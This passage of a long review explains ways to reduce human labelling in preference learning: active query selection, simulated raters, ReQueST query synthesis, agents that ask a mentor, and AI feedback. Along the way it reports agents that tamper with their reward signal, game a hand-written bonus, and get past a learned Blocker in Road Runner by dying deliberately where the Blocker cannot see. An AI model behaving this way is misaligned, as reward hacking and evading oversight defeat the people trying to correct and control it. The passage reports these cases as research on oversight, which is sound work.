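If DPO mainly needs contrast, it may not need many labels. Melikidze and colleagues also paired answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model with answers from a 32-billion-parameter one and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. This requires no labels, and the policy gained 13.7 points, more than with any of the active rules. A reward model trained on the same data did poorly, gaining only 10 points, and the data worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. Still, the method is worth trying before buying labels for DPO on everyday tasks.

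Oh and colleagues offer another possible explanation, which is that modern language models learn so much in their initial training that random examples are enough to steer them, and that selection may help larger models even less. The evidence on size is mixed. Lin and colleagues note that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. But choosing pairs helped the DeepMind policy, which was larger than any of the four that Oh and colleagues trained. No experiment described here trained a policy with more than 9 billion parameters, so how selection would affect the largest current models is unknown.

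### Replaying labels from people

In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used about 93,000 human-labelled comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They hid the labels and revealed each one only when their software selected that comparison.

Choosing queries by expected information gain was no better than choosing at random on these posts. The software scored each query separately but selected them in large batches, so a batch often contained several versions of one question. Only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. Melo and colleagues therefore added a bonus for prompts unlike those already labelled. Their reward model then needed 33% fewer labels than with random choice to predict people's preferences equally well. On summaries of news articles, which weren't in the training data, it needed 68%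 fewer.

In the other studies' terms, these are savings of 1.5-fold and 3.1-fold. The Reddit saving stayed between 31% and 33% when the researchers replaced the underlying 7-billion-parameter language model with 70- and 140-billion-parameter models, which is evidence that selection still helps as models grow. But they measured only the reward model's predictions and didn't train a policy.

Melo and colleagues could also have used a stronger random baseline. The collection has only about 14,000 different prompts, so random draws repeat many of them. Using every prompt once before repeating any would require no extra labels and might close some of the gap. It probably wouldn't close the whole gap, because they found that the information score and the bonus for new prompts both contributed.

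Shin and colleagues ran a much smaller test with six people, who taught a simulated agent to reach a goal in a maze. The ensemble of reward models couldn't update fast enough to choose questions while a person waited, so each person first labelled 100 random pairs of clips. The software then picked 15 of those labels to learn from.

| How the 15 labels were chosen | Average over six people | All 600 labels pooled |
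|---|---|---|
| At random | 119.8 | 122.5 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 117.3 | 122.6 |
| Information gain | 116.8 | 103.6 |

Training on the true reward scored 134.6. Choosing questions by disagreement led by only 0.1 in the pooled data, and random choice did slightly better for the average person, although the paper's main text reports that disagreement performed best. With a simulated rater in the same maze, disagreement had reached 86% of the performance possible with the true reward, and random choice 72%.

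Shin and colleagues blame the small pool, since a method that looks for rare informative pairs will find few among 100. This explanation is plausible and fits the tie at 600 labels, but a test with six people and one maze can't show whether the pool or the human answers caused the difference.

In their simulations, the result also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. With one algorithm, choosing questions by disagreement beat random choice on 14 of 16 datasets, but with another, random choice did better in both mazes they tested.

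### What simulated raters leave out

Simulated raters are cheap, don't tire, and let researchers repeat an experiment as often as they like. But they may make active selection in particular look better than it is, because active methods tend to pick pairs that people find hard to tell apart, as Hejna and Sadigh's volunteers did. If people judge such a pair correctly only 65% of the time instead of 90%, each answer gives 0.07 bits of information instead of 0.53.

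One response is to build mistakes into the simulated rater, as the 2021 benchmark B-Pref does. *PB$^2$* (2025) describes a rater modelled on one of B-Pref's. It answers at random when two clips have similar total rewards R₁ and R₂, meaning that

|R₁ − R₂| < ε × max(R₁, R₂)

With ε = 0.1, for example, it can't tell a total of 95 from a total of 100, but always prefers 100 to 85.

Adding random mistakes to a simulated rater copies only one kind of human error. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a test with five volunteers and gives examples of pairs where most of them preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the other one looked clumsy or indirect, even though the screen displayed both totals. They were judging by a different standard from the true reward, which random mistakes would not reproduce.

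Simulated raters for language models learn from human judgements, so they can pick up some of these standards. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) compared machine-made scores with people's choices on about 5,200 pairs and found 68% agreement. Melo and colleagues put the usual agreement between human labellers at 60% to 75%, so a machine may agree with a person about as often as another person does. But a single machine repeats the same errors throughout an experiment, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

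The DeepMind experiment is open to this problem because the same simulated rater supplied the training labels and graded the final policies. Any policy that learned the rater's quirks would have had a higher win rate. Asghari and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to people because the rater is so much larger than the policy that its choices are about as complex as a person's. But the rater's answers also follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, as the reward model assumes, and people's answers may not.

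Choosing questions may also help more when the task is less random. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a crowd of raters and asked them about the cases where the policy was least certain. The gain was clearest when actions had predictable results, since uncertainty is then easier to measure and remove.

Developers who pay real annotators sometimes avoid the hardest questions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on one of the judges that Oh and colleagues used, describes nearly the reverse of uncertainty sampling. Many pairs were extremely ambiguous, so annotators started with objective, uncontroversial ones and discarded any pair they couldn't decide.

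### The missing live trial

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had people answer chosen and random comparisons live, with the same number of labels for each. Recent user studies instead compare one way of choosing or presenting questions with another. In *CRED* (2026), people answered six queries per robot task from each of three methods, and found the new method's queries easier to evaluate. The user study for *Asking Smarter Questions* varied what the robot assumed beforehand and whether people received an explanation of what it needed to learn. The software in that study updated its estimate after every answer.

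*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a study that limited users' time instead of the number of labels. Expert users had 21 minutes with each of two tools, one that showed pairs of behaviours and one that let them explore groups. Limiting time is also a better way to compare chosen questions with random ones, because it accounts for any extra time the chosen ones take.

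*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) uses a suitable design in a neighbouring field, detecting hate speech in German TikTok comments. It compares active and random selection with the same budget of up to 530 human labels, and repeats both with labels from a language model.

A trial on preferences might collect 2,000 labels for each method, then have people compare the two resulting policies 1,000 times. At one minute per answer and $15 an hour, those 5,000 answers would cost $1,250 in wages. At $180 each for expert labels, they would cost $900,000. A result near 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and variation between training runs would add to that. The cheap version could therefore reveal a large advantage but would probably miss a small one.

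## Asking people about simulated behaviour

An acquisition function can only choose from the available behaviour. If a delivery van has never crashed, none of its recordings show a crash for people to label. The reward model then has to extrapolate from ordinary driving, and may score faster driving as better in every situation.

With *model-based reinforcement learning*, people can judge behaviour that the system has never carried out. The system trains a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Feeding each prediction back into the model with another action produces a *rollout*, a simulated stretch of behaviour that a person can judge like a recording. *Pool-based selection* means choosing existing behaviour to ask about, while *query synthesis* means constructing a new question.

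Suppose the van is travelling at 15 metres per second, 30 metres behind a parked lorry, and its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. The driver braked in time in every recording, but the dynamics model can still simulate a drive without braking, in which the van hits the lorry after two seconds. A person labels the last moments of that simulation unsafe. These labels train the reward model to penalise collisions, so no real collision is needed.

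### How ReQueST builds its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, developed this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST.

1. An agent explores without any labels, and the recordings train a generative model of starting states and of what follows each action.
2. The software constructs four rollouts, each for a different purpose.
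3. A person marks every step of them as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. An ensemble of reward models trains on all the labels so far, and the process returns to step 2 until the person is satisfied with the rollouts.
5. The agent goes to work, using the dynamics model to plan actions with high predicted reward.

In step 2, the software looks for the rollout τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is the acquisition function, p(τ) is the probability of the rollout under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Starting from some rollout, the software repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction raises this total. There are four versions of J:

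| J rewards | What the labels correct | Example with the van |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Bad behaviour that the reward model overrates | Driving on without braking |
| Low predicted reward | A shortage of dangerous examples | Swerving off the road |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | An unclear border between good and bad | Braking with 20 metres left and stopping 1.25 metres short |
| Distance from labelled behaviour | Gaps in the labels | Reversing away from the lorry |

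The high-reward rollouts guard most directly against reward hacking, because they can expose the reward model's errors in simulation, before the agent acts.

### The 2019 experiments

Reddy and colleagues used simulated users and three tasks. In the first, an agent had to cross a square to a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The reward model trained with ReQueST recognised every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. In two baselines, the simulated users labelled only behaviour from the training environment, where the agent followed the current reward model in one baseline and acted at random in the other. Neither baseline's reward model learned to recognise any unsafe states, and the agents failed 75% of the time.

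In this task, the first demonstrations ended at a goal up and to the right of the start, so the reward model gave high scores to everything further in that direction. ReQueST's first high-reward queries therefore lay in the far corner, beyond the goal. The user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error.

The second task was a car-racing video game. ReQueST again did better than the baselines, whose queries rarely showed the car leaving the road. Removing the low-reward queries hurt performance most here, whereas in the navigation task only removing the uncertain queries hurt it. Each constructed racing clip had 50 steps, so one round of four clips required 200 labels.

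The third task was recognising handwritten digits. The baseline could draw its queries only from images of 5 to 9, and the test used 0 to 4. ReQueST's generative model had trained on unlabelled images of all ten digits, so ReQueST could construct the ones in the test, and it is unsurprising that it did better. The navigation result supports asking about unvisited places, but it doesn't test a learned simulator. The researchers wrote the dynamics model by hand, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map.

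In a fairer comparison, where the baseline used random samples from the same generative model, ReQueST needed fewer labels on all three tasks, so optimising the rollouts does help. But when the test conditions matched the training conditions, in navigation and digit recognition, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse. Constructed questions are most useful when the system will later face situations that its recordings don't cover.

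### A test with people in three dimensions

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the simulated users with contractors. The agent saw only first-person video and had to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version of the task, the agent could fall off the edge of the arena. In another, it could corrupt its reward by bumping into the blocks that transmitted it.

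Twenty contractors first spent 160 hours exploring the arena, with instructions to stay safe, and their 15,000 recordings trained the simulator. One contractor then spent 10 hours judging 700 simulated clips by drawing a curve of how well the agent was doing from moment to moment. The first 500 clips followed random actions. Of the other 200, half were constructed to have high predicted reward and half to have low predicted reward.

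In the version with the edge, even in its best case, a standard algorithm trained on the true reward fell off more than 900 times before it learned not to. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes while exploring. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with three for the standard algorithm and one for random movement. In the version with the blocks, the standard algorithm mostly learned to tamper with its reward, and only ReQueST produced an agent that could do the task.

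Performance stopped improving after about 250 of the 700 clips, and most of the expense was in building the simulator. At $15 an hour, the 10 hours of feedback would cost $150 and the 160 hours of exploration $2,400. Training the simulator also took eight graphics chips about two weeks, which at $2 per chip-hour adds about $5,400. Exploration and training together would therefore cost about 50 times as much as the feedback. Even if the judge were an expert at $170 an hour, the feedback would cost only $1,700. A project that wants only to save labels would rarely build a simulator for a single task. Building one makes more sense if 900 accidents are unacceptable, or if many tasks can share it.

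The type of feedback mattered too. The agent ate barely one apple when contractors could only mark moments as good, neutral or unsafe, as in 2019. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed an apple being eaten, so the reward model had very few good moments to learn from.

Two details weaken the case for safety. To make the agent eat apples instead of standing beside them, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for a high predicted reward followed by a sudden drop. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away. They also chose the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual environment, which they acknowledge wouldn't be possible where accidents have real consequences.

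### What learned dynamics saves

A dynamics model can reduce the number of real trials without reducing the number of labels. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) built comparisons from rollouts that their robot's planner had already simulated. They compared their method, MoP-RL, with PEBBLE in a simple maze, giving each 60 simulated labels. MoP-RL reached the goal every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200.

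But MoP-RL had already used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's initial exploration. Including these, one user requires 1,030 runs with MoP-RL and 350 with PEBBLE. If both methods can reuse their preparation for later users, their totals are equal after five users, at 1,150 runs each. In a version of the maze where the agent saw only images, MoP-RL succeeded 25% of the time with 1,000 labels and PEBBLE never succeeded.

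Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, do save labels, though without constructing any queries. Their method, REED, trains part of the reward model to predict what follows each action, using everything the policy has done. The few labels then only have to teach which outcomes are good. These are its scores with simulated labels, averaged over training, where 1 matches a policy trained on the true reward:

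| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | Better REED version, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walking | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Two-legged walking | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| Cheetah running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Metcalf and colleagues say REED matches existing methods with a tenth of the labels. It matches PEBBLE with a tenth of the labels on one of the three tasks, though when both have 50 labels, REED does much better than PEBBLE on all three. One of REED's two versions also failed completely on two robot-arm tasks.

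### Questions that people can't recognise

Query synthesis can produce questions that people cannot interpret. In *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle is Used* (1992), Baum and Lang had people label constructed images of handwritten characters, and many of the images resembled no character. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) still lists uninterpretable questions as a common argument against query synthesis, although it proves that choosing the questions can make learning far more efficient in theory.

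ReQueST's λ is meant to prevent this, but in the racing game the clips were incomprehensible even when λ was high. Reddy and colleagues had to start each clip from a real recorded state and keep the later states close to the dynamics model's predictions. Rahtz and colleagues' contractors saw apples appear and disappear, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The contractors were instructed to draw a zero when they couldn't tell what was happening, so the project paid for those labels but got little information from them.

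Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, try to construct questions that people can answer confidently. They represent a person's ideal and the available options as points in space, and assume that people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal. If A and B are the squared distances from the ideal to the first and second options, the probability of choosing the first is

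P = 1 / [1 + exp(−(B − A) / (σ√(A² + B²)))]

where σ sets the amount of noise. With σ = 0.5, A = 1 and B = 4, the person chooses the first option 81% of the time. With A = 101 and B = 104, the difference is still 3, but the probability falls to 51%, because both options are far from anything the person wants.

Their method, Info-Synth, aims to maximise information gain under this formula. It places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate of the ideal, along the direction in which that estimate is least certain. Each option's distance from the estimate is roughly the square root of the total variance. If the variances in two directions are 9 and 1, each option lies about 3.2 units (√10) from the estimate along the first direction. The options move closer together as the estimate improves. Calculating the pair directly also avoids scoring a large pool while the person waits.

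Info-Synth beat random questions on artificial data and when tuning a simulated robot's steering. In a third experiment, Nadagouda and colleagues used stored human choices between summaries of Reddit posts. They couldn't ask about new summaries, so the software looked for existing pairs close to the ideal query. This predicted the person's choices about as well as searching the whole pool and took much less computing time.

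Nobody answered Info-Synth's constructed questions live. In the steering experiment, the automatic judge became more certain as the difference in tracking error between the two results grew, so the experiment couldn't test the assumption that people struggle with very different options. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) tried both selecting and constructing pairs to learn what a controller should aim for, using 20 comparisons for each method instead of 280. The controller trained on selected pairs behaved much like the one trained on all 280, while the one trained on constructed pairs used gentler inputs.

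### When the simulator is wrong

A clear and realistic clip can still be wrong about what would happen. Suppose the van's dynamics model was trained only on dry roads. It predicts that braking at once will stop the van 11.25 metres short of the lorry, and a person correctly labels that rollout safe. On ice, where braking might slow the van by only 1.5 metres per second each second, the van would need 75 metres to stop and would hit the lorry. More labels wouldn't help, because the mistake is in the dynamics model.

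In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) separate the two kinds of error mathematically for cases such as intensive care, where a system can learn from old records but can't experiment on patients. For comparisons drawn from the records, they prove a limit on the policy's shortfall with two terms added together. One shrinks as the number of labels grows, and the other shrinks only as the number of recorded steps grows.

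Their own method, Sim-OPRL, asks people about simulated rollouts that could plausibly come from the best policy, but it chooses the final policy cautiously, by subtracting the uncertainties about the reward and the dynamics from the predicted reward. A plan with a predicted reward of 10 and uncertainties of 1 and 4 scores 5, so it ranks below a plan with a predicted reward of 8 and uncertainties of 1 and 1, which scores 6. Pace and colleagues report better results with this method than with Shin and colleagues' approach of asking about recorded behaviour. The subtraction works only if the estimated uncertainty is high where there is little recorded data.

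The simulator doesn't always need examples of the disaster. When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording with a fall or a touched block and collected new feedback, the agent was about as safe as before. A person can mark the last metres before the van hits the lorry as unsafe, even if the simulator can't depict the crash. This only works when the approach to danger is visible. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a single movement of the gripper would drop the cup.

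Better video models have made simulators of real robots more practical. *WorldGym* (2025) trained its simulator on recordings from nine kinds of robot in five days on two graphics chips, which would cost about $480 at $2 per chip-hour. But errors still build up when a model predicts from its own earlier output. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) trains a model on its own rollouts to reduce these errors, and people preferred the result 80% of the time in blind comparisons.

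However, those people were judging the video, not the robot's behaviour. WorldGym and *World-Gymnast* (2026) both use GPT-4o to judge whether the robot succeeded. World-Gymnast trains robot policies inside a video model, and its prompt includes a warning that the video may contain artefacts. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) trains a small reward model on an AI system's judgements of simulated robot videos. These projects show that current simulators are good enough to train and test robots in, but they don't measure how many human labels a constructed video could save.

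## Deciding when to ask for help during a task

A project can collect thousands of stored or simulated clips, pick the most informative ones, and send them to a person a week later. But a system in the middle of a task has to decide whether to act on what it has already learned or stop and ask first. It can usually ask only about its current situation, and it needs the answer before it acts. Wrongly deciding not to ask may cause an accident.

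### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the decision to a price. At each step the agent chooses an action and also chooses whether to see the reward for it. Seeing the reward costs c, and the agent earns the reward either way. It tries to maximise its total reward minus its total payments, or equivalently to minimise

E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c × Q_t) ]

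where μ* is the average reward of the best action, R_t is the reward at step t, and Q_t is 1 if the agent paid to look and 0 if it didn't.

Take an agent with only two actions, A and B, a problem known as a two-armed bandit after the slot machine. A always pays 0.5, and the agent knows this. B pays the same amount every time, but that amount is equally likely to be 1 or 0. Looking costs 2. An agent that never looks expects 0.5 per step whatever it does. An agent that tries B once and looks can use the better action from then on, which pays 0.75 per step on average. With n steps left, the look is therefore worth

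0.25 × (n − 1) − 2

That is 22.75 with 100 steps left, 0.25 with 10 steps left, and zero with 9. Krueger and colleagues point out that in bandit problems the best strategy is to look for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a look knows no more at the next step and has less time to use what it might learn.

Deciding when to stop looking is harder if rewards are noisy, because two looks can be valuable even when one is worthless. Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, while arm B gives 1 or 0 at random. There is a 20% chance that B is a good arm, which gives 1 on 80% of tries, and an 80% chance that it is a bad one, which gives 1 on only 20%. After one success, B's expected reward is 0.5, so the agent would still choose A. An agent that values looks one at a time would therefore never try B. After two successes, though, B's expected reward is 0.68, and the agent should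 switch. If 1,000 steps are left and each look subtracts 2 from the total reward, trying B, and trying it again only if the first try succeeds, gains about 12.8 in later reward on average and loses about 3.

Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule that estimates how many looks in a row it would take to change which action seems best. The agent keeps looking only while all those looks together would cost less than the loss it expects from settling on an action now. In simulated bandits, this rule never quite beat the best alternative at any single cost, but it was more reliable when the cost changed.

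They also tested tiny problems in which actions lead from one state to another: a chain of ten states, a ten-state path that forks at the end, and a 4 × 4 grid. On the forked path, methods that estimated the value of each reward separately did best, because they didn't query rewards in states that the agent passes through whatever it does, like the opening position in chess. On the chain and the grid, it was better to simulate several query strategies and choose the one that performed best. When each query carried a large penalty, never querying did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues say that the experiments aren't a rigorous evaluation, and they leave large state spaces to future work.

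### A person who blocks accidents and then leaves

Seeing the reward after an action is too late if the action has already hurt somebody. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person check each action before it took effect:

1. The agent proposes an action. The person lets it through or replaces it with a safe one, and a replacement also earns the agent a penalty.
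2. The software stores each decision as a label.
3. A classifier, the Blocker, trains on the labels to imitate the person's decisions.
4. The person leaves, and the Blocker checks every action from then on.

Two of the researchers did the blocking in three Atari games, for about four and a half hours at the start of training. They chose "catastrophes" that a player can avoid at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting the player's own barriers. The agents learned both games without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

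The Blocker has to stay on permanently, because agents that received a large penalty for catastrophes but were not blocked never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the network kept forgetting to avoid the forbidden action. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking that action varied between one in a billion and 30%.

The human time needed, C, is

C = t × N = t × ρ × N_cat

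where t is the time per label and N the number of labelled steps. N is also the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, N_cat, times the number of steps the person watches for each one, ρ. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N_cat was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

ρ was that low only because an untrained agent blunders constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, ρ rose to about 100,000. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop watching, or about $40,000 in wages at $15 an hour, to teach one very simple rule. A more competent agent can therefore be more expensive to supervise. Saunders and colleagues also considered Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Even at 0.1 seconds per frame, which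 they take as the limit for a person, watching all of them would take about 2,800 hours, or 69 working weeks.

"Trial without Error" suggests letting the person take a break while the agent is far from danger or in a part of the game that the Blocker, a model trained to imitate the person's interventions, already handles well. An algorithm would then have to decide when to call the person back, without missing any new kind of catastrophe.

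*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) added a learned dynamics model. Before each action, the system simulates up to ten steps ahead, and if the Blocker predicts a catastrophe in any of them, a planner chooses a different action. This helps when blocking only the last action before a catastrophe would be too late. In one task, for example, a puck must avoid an obstacle but needs several steps to brake. The 2017 method worked when the puck could stop at once but failed on this task and on three others with simulated robots. The new method had almost no catastrophes with either puck and fewer than the 2017 method on the robot tasks.

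Xu and colleagues found a reduction in accidents, but they didn't measure any reduction in labels. Both methods relied on the same kind of Blocker. Human oversight took about three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, because the person only had to mark the obstacle, not work out which actions would lead to it. To keep ρ low, Xu and colleagues sometimes started the agent next to the obstacle and hid the penalties so that it wouldn't learn to stay away.

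Robotics researchers still rely on people to take over from robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the operator generally has to monitor the robot, choose when to intervene, and supply the correction. ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how novel and how risky a situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the robot can still learn something when the operator's correction is clumsy. *UniIntervene++* itself trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do, and when to hand back control, with a person only as a backup.

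### Guarantees when some mistakes are final

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a simple example to show why trial and error can't be safe in general. One action gives a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to a *trap*, a state that gives a reward of 0 and has no way out. If nothing indicates which action is which, every algorithm fails in one of the two possible worlds. Several theorems show what an agent can achieve if it can hand a decision to a person, whom Kosoy calls the advisor and later papers call the mentor.

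Kosoy's advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and must take the best action with at least some minimum probability ε. The agent starts with a finite list of N hypotheses about how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It acts on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still finds plausible. Such an action is safe because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor, watches what it does, and updates its beliefs.

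If the agent plans about H steps ahead, the theorem limits its total loss compared with the best policy to the order of H^(3/4), and the number of times it delegates to its advisor to the order of H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is 10 delegations for H = 10,000 and 100 for H = 100 million. The agent can end up performing much better than its advisor, who may be mediocre as long as they are safe. But the constants are large, and both limits also grow with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply them by 1,000. The proof also covers only a finite number of states.

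*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the finite lists with an infinite set of models of the world. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them until their combined probability reaches β, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward among them. It defers to the mentor at random, more often when it thinks the mentor might get much more reward than this policy would, and always when the policy's worst-case reward is zero.

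Imagine an accident that has never happened and that nobody thought to describe. One of the agent's models matches reality exactly until the accident and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can rule this model out before the accident happens. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it under consideration and sees no benefit in causing the accident. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent ever being the first to cause it is at most

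(1 − β) / w

where w is the belief the agent gave that model at the start. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.99999 limits the probability to 1%, while a β of 0.95 gives a limit of 50, which is meaningless for a probability.

The mentor in this theorem only has to avoid causing dangers, and doesn't have to list or recognise them. In the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter can't say how fast this happens, so a project can't use the result to work out how many hours of a mentor's time to buy. They also acknowledge that the calculations are intractable.

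Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) give a rate in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. When the agent asks, the mentor shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent's loss is the mentor's probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into so many separate regions that the agent never asks about most of them. It has to guess in those regions, and the small risks from wrong guesses add up.

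Their positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also requires *local generalisation*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L × (distance from s to s′)

Here m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step. With L = 0.02, reusing the mentor's answer from a situation 0.5 units away changes the risk by at most one percentage point. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks for help when the current situation is too far from every earlier query where the mentor chose the action it is about to take, and occasionally at random.

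As T grows, the agent's loss falls to zero and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The share of steps with a query therefore falls, but very slowly unless n is tiny. Leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a query, if T is 1 million | T at which the share is 10% |
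|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 million |
| 3 | 37% | 10^14 |
| 10 | 72% | 10^42 |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer queries. But a camera image contains millions of numbers, so the theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without giving a practical estimate of how many queries that would take.

An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still achieve nothing, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the guarantee to total reward. It covers worlds where some actions can't be undone and the agent may never see the same state twice. Over time, both the average shortfall from the mentor's reward and the rate of queries go to zero. The upper bound on the average shortfall again depends on the dimension n, and with n = 10 it falls by less than half over the first million steps.

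### When the premises fail

All this depends on the agent detecting that a situation is unfamiliar. Saunders and colleagues' first Blocker for Road Runner failed in a situation unlike any in its training data. In Road Runner, a player can score extra points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the corner and waited there to be killed. The Blocker didn't intervene, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

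Plaut and colleagues reply in both papers that their agent needs only a measure of distance to earlier queries, which existing detectors of unusual inputs might supply. But the 2025 paper calls detecting unusual inputs "far from trivial". The Road Runner result suggests that it is even harder when the agent benefits from the detector's mistakes, because the agent then searches for those mistakes through ordinary trial and error.

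Similar situations may also call for different actions. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, copying the answer from one to the other could be a serious mistake. They answer that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this description as long as it can measure the distances. The theorem then holds, but a distance measure that separates 3 mm from 3.1 mm already contains the medical knowledge that the agent was supposed to get by asking. Kosoy's theorem and Cohen and Hutter's don't need similarity, but they assume that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses.

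The helper can be wrong as well. Saunders and colleagues found mistakes in the 20,000 labels used to train the failed Blocker. Correcting labels for 20 minutes and retraining cut the death rate by a factor of 20. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person who only watches may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions. For example, an administrator might approve ten commands one at a time, each harmless alone, that together erase the backups, but would never have typed all ten. Letting the mentor act avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if the mentor's own habits are unsafe, because Plaut and colleagues only guarantee results close to the mentor's. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

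Finally, the answer has to arrive in time. The van in the earlier example has to start braking within 0.75 seconds to avoid hitting the parked lorry. If it drives on while a person takes 0.8 seconds to answer, as in Pong, it will hit the lorry at 3 metres per second. Saunders and colleagues note that some systems can hold back a doubtful action until someone reviews it, and that a computer task can be slowed down, though this also slows the learning.

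When an agent can't wait for an answer, someone has to be on call, and Krueger and colleagues point out that this is costly in itself. An expert paid $170 an hour costs $1,360 for an eight-hour shift, which is $136 per answer if the agent asks ten questions and $1,360 if it asks only one. The theorems limit the number of queries, but asking fewer questions reduces the cost of on-call experts only if the agent can go a whole shift without an expert on call.

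## Taking labels from AI models, rubrics and automatic checks

*AI feedback* is the usual name for labels that come from an AI model instead of a person. When an AI model replaces an expert on call, the project pays only for the answers it uses.

People also use the looser term "synthetic data", which can mean prompts, answers or judgements produced by a model. Model-written prompts save people from inventing questions, and model-written answers save them from demonstrating a task, but only model-made judgements replace the human label for which of two answers is better. In ordinary RLHF, a model already writes both answers in a comparison, and a person still has to choose between them.

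### How a model makes a label

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the procedure in detail. They had Google's PaLM 2 language models compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with a prompt made up of these parts:

1. Instructions, which either just ask for the better summary or define coherence, accuracy and coverage at length, as a guide for human raters would.
2. In some versions, one or more worked examples.
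3. The post and the two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.
4. An unfinished ending such as "Preferred Summary=", so that the next thing the model writes should be a number.

A language model gives every possible continuation a probability. The researchers took the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.56 and "2" has 0.24, the label is 0.56 / 0.80, or 70% in favour of the first summary. Labels usually agreed better with people's when the researchers first had the model explain which summary was better, then added that explanation to the prompt before asking for the number.

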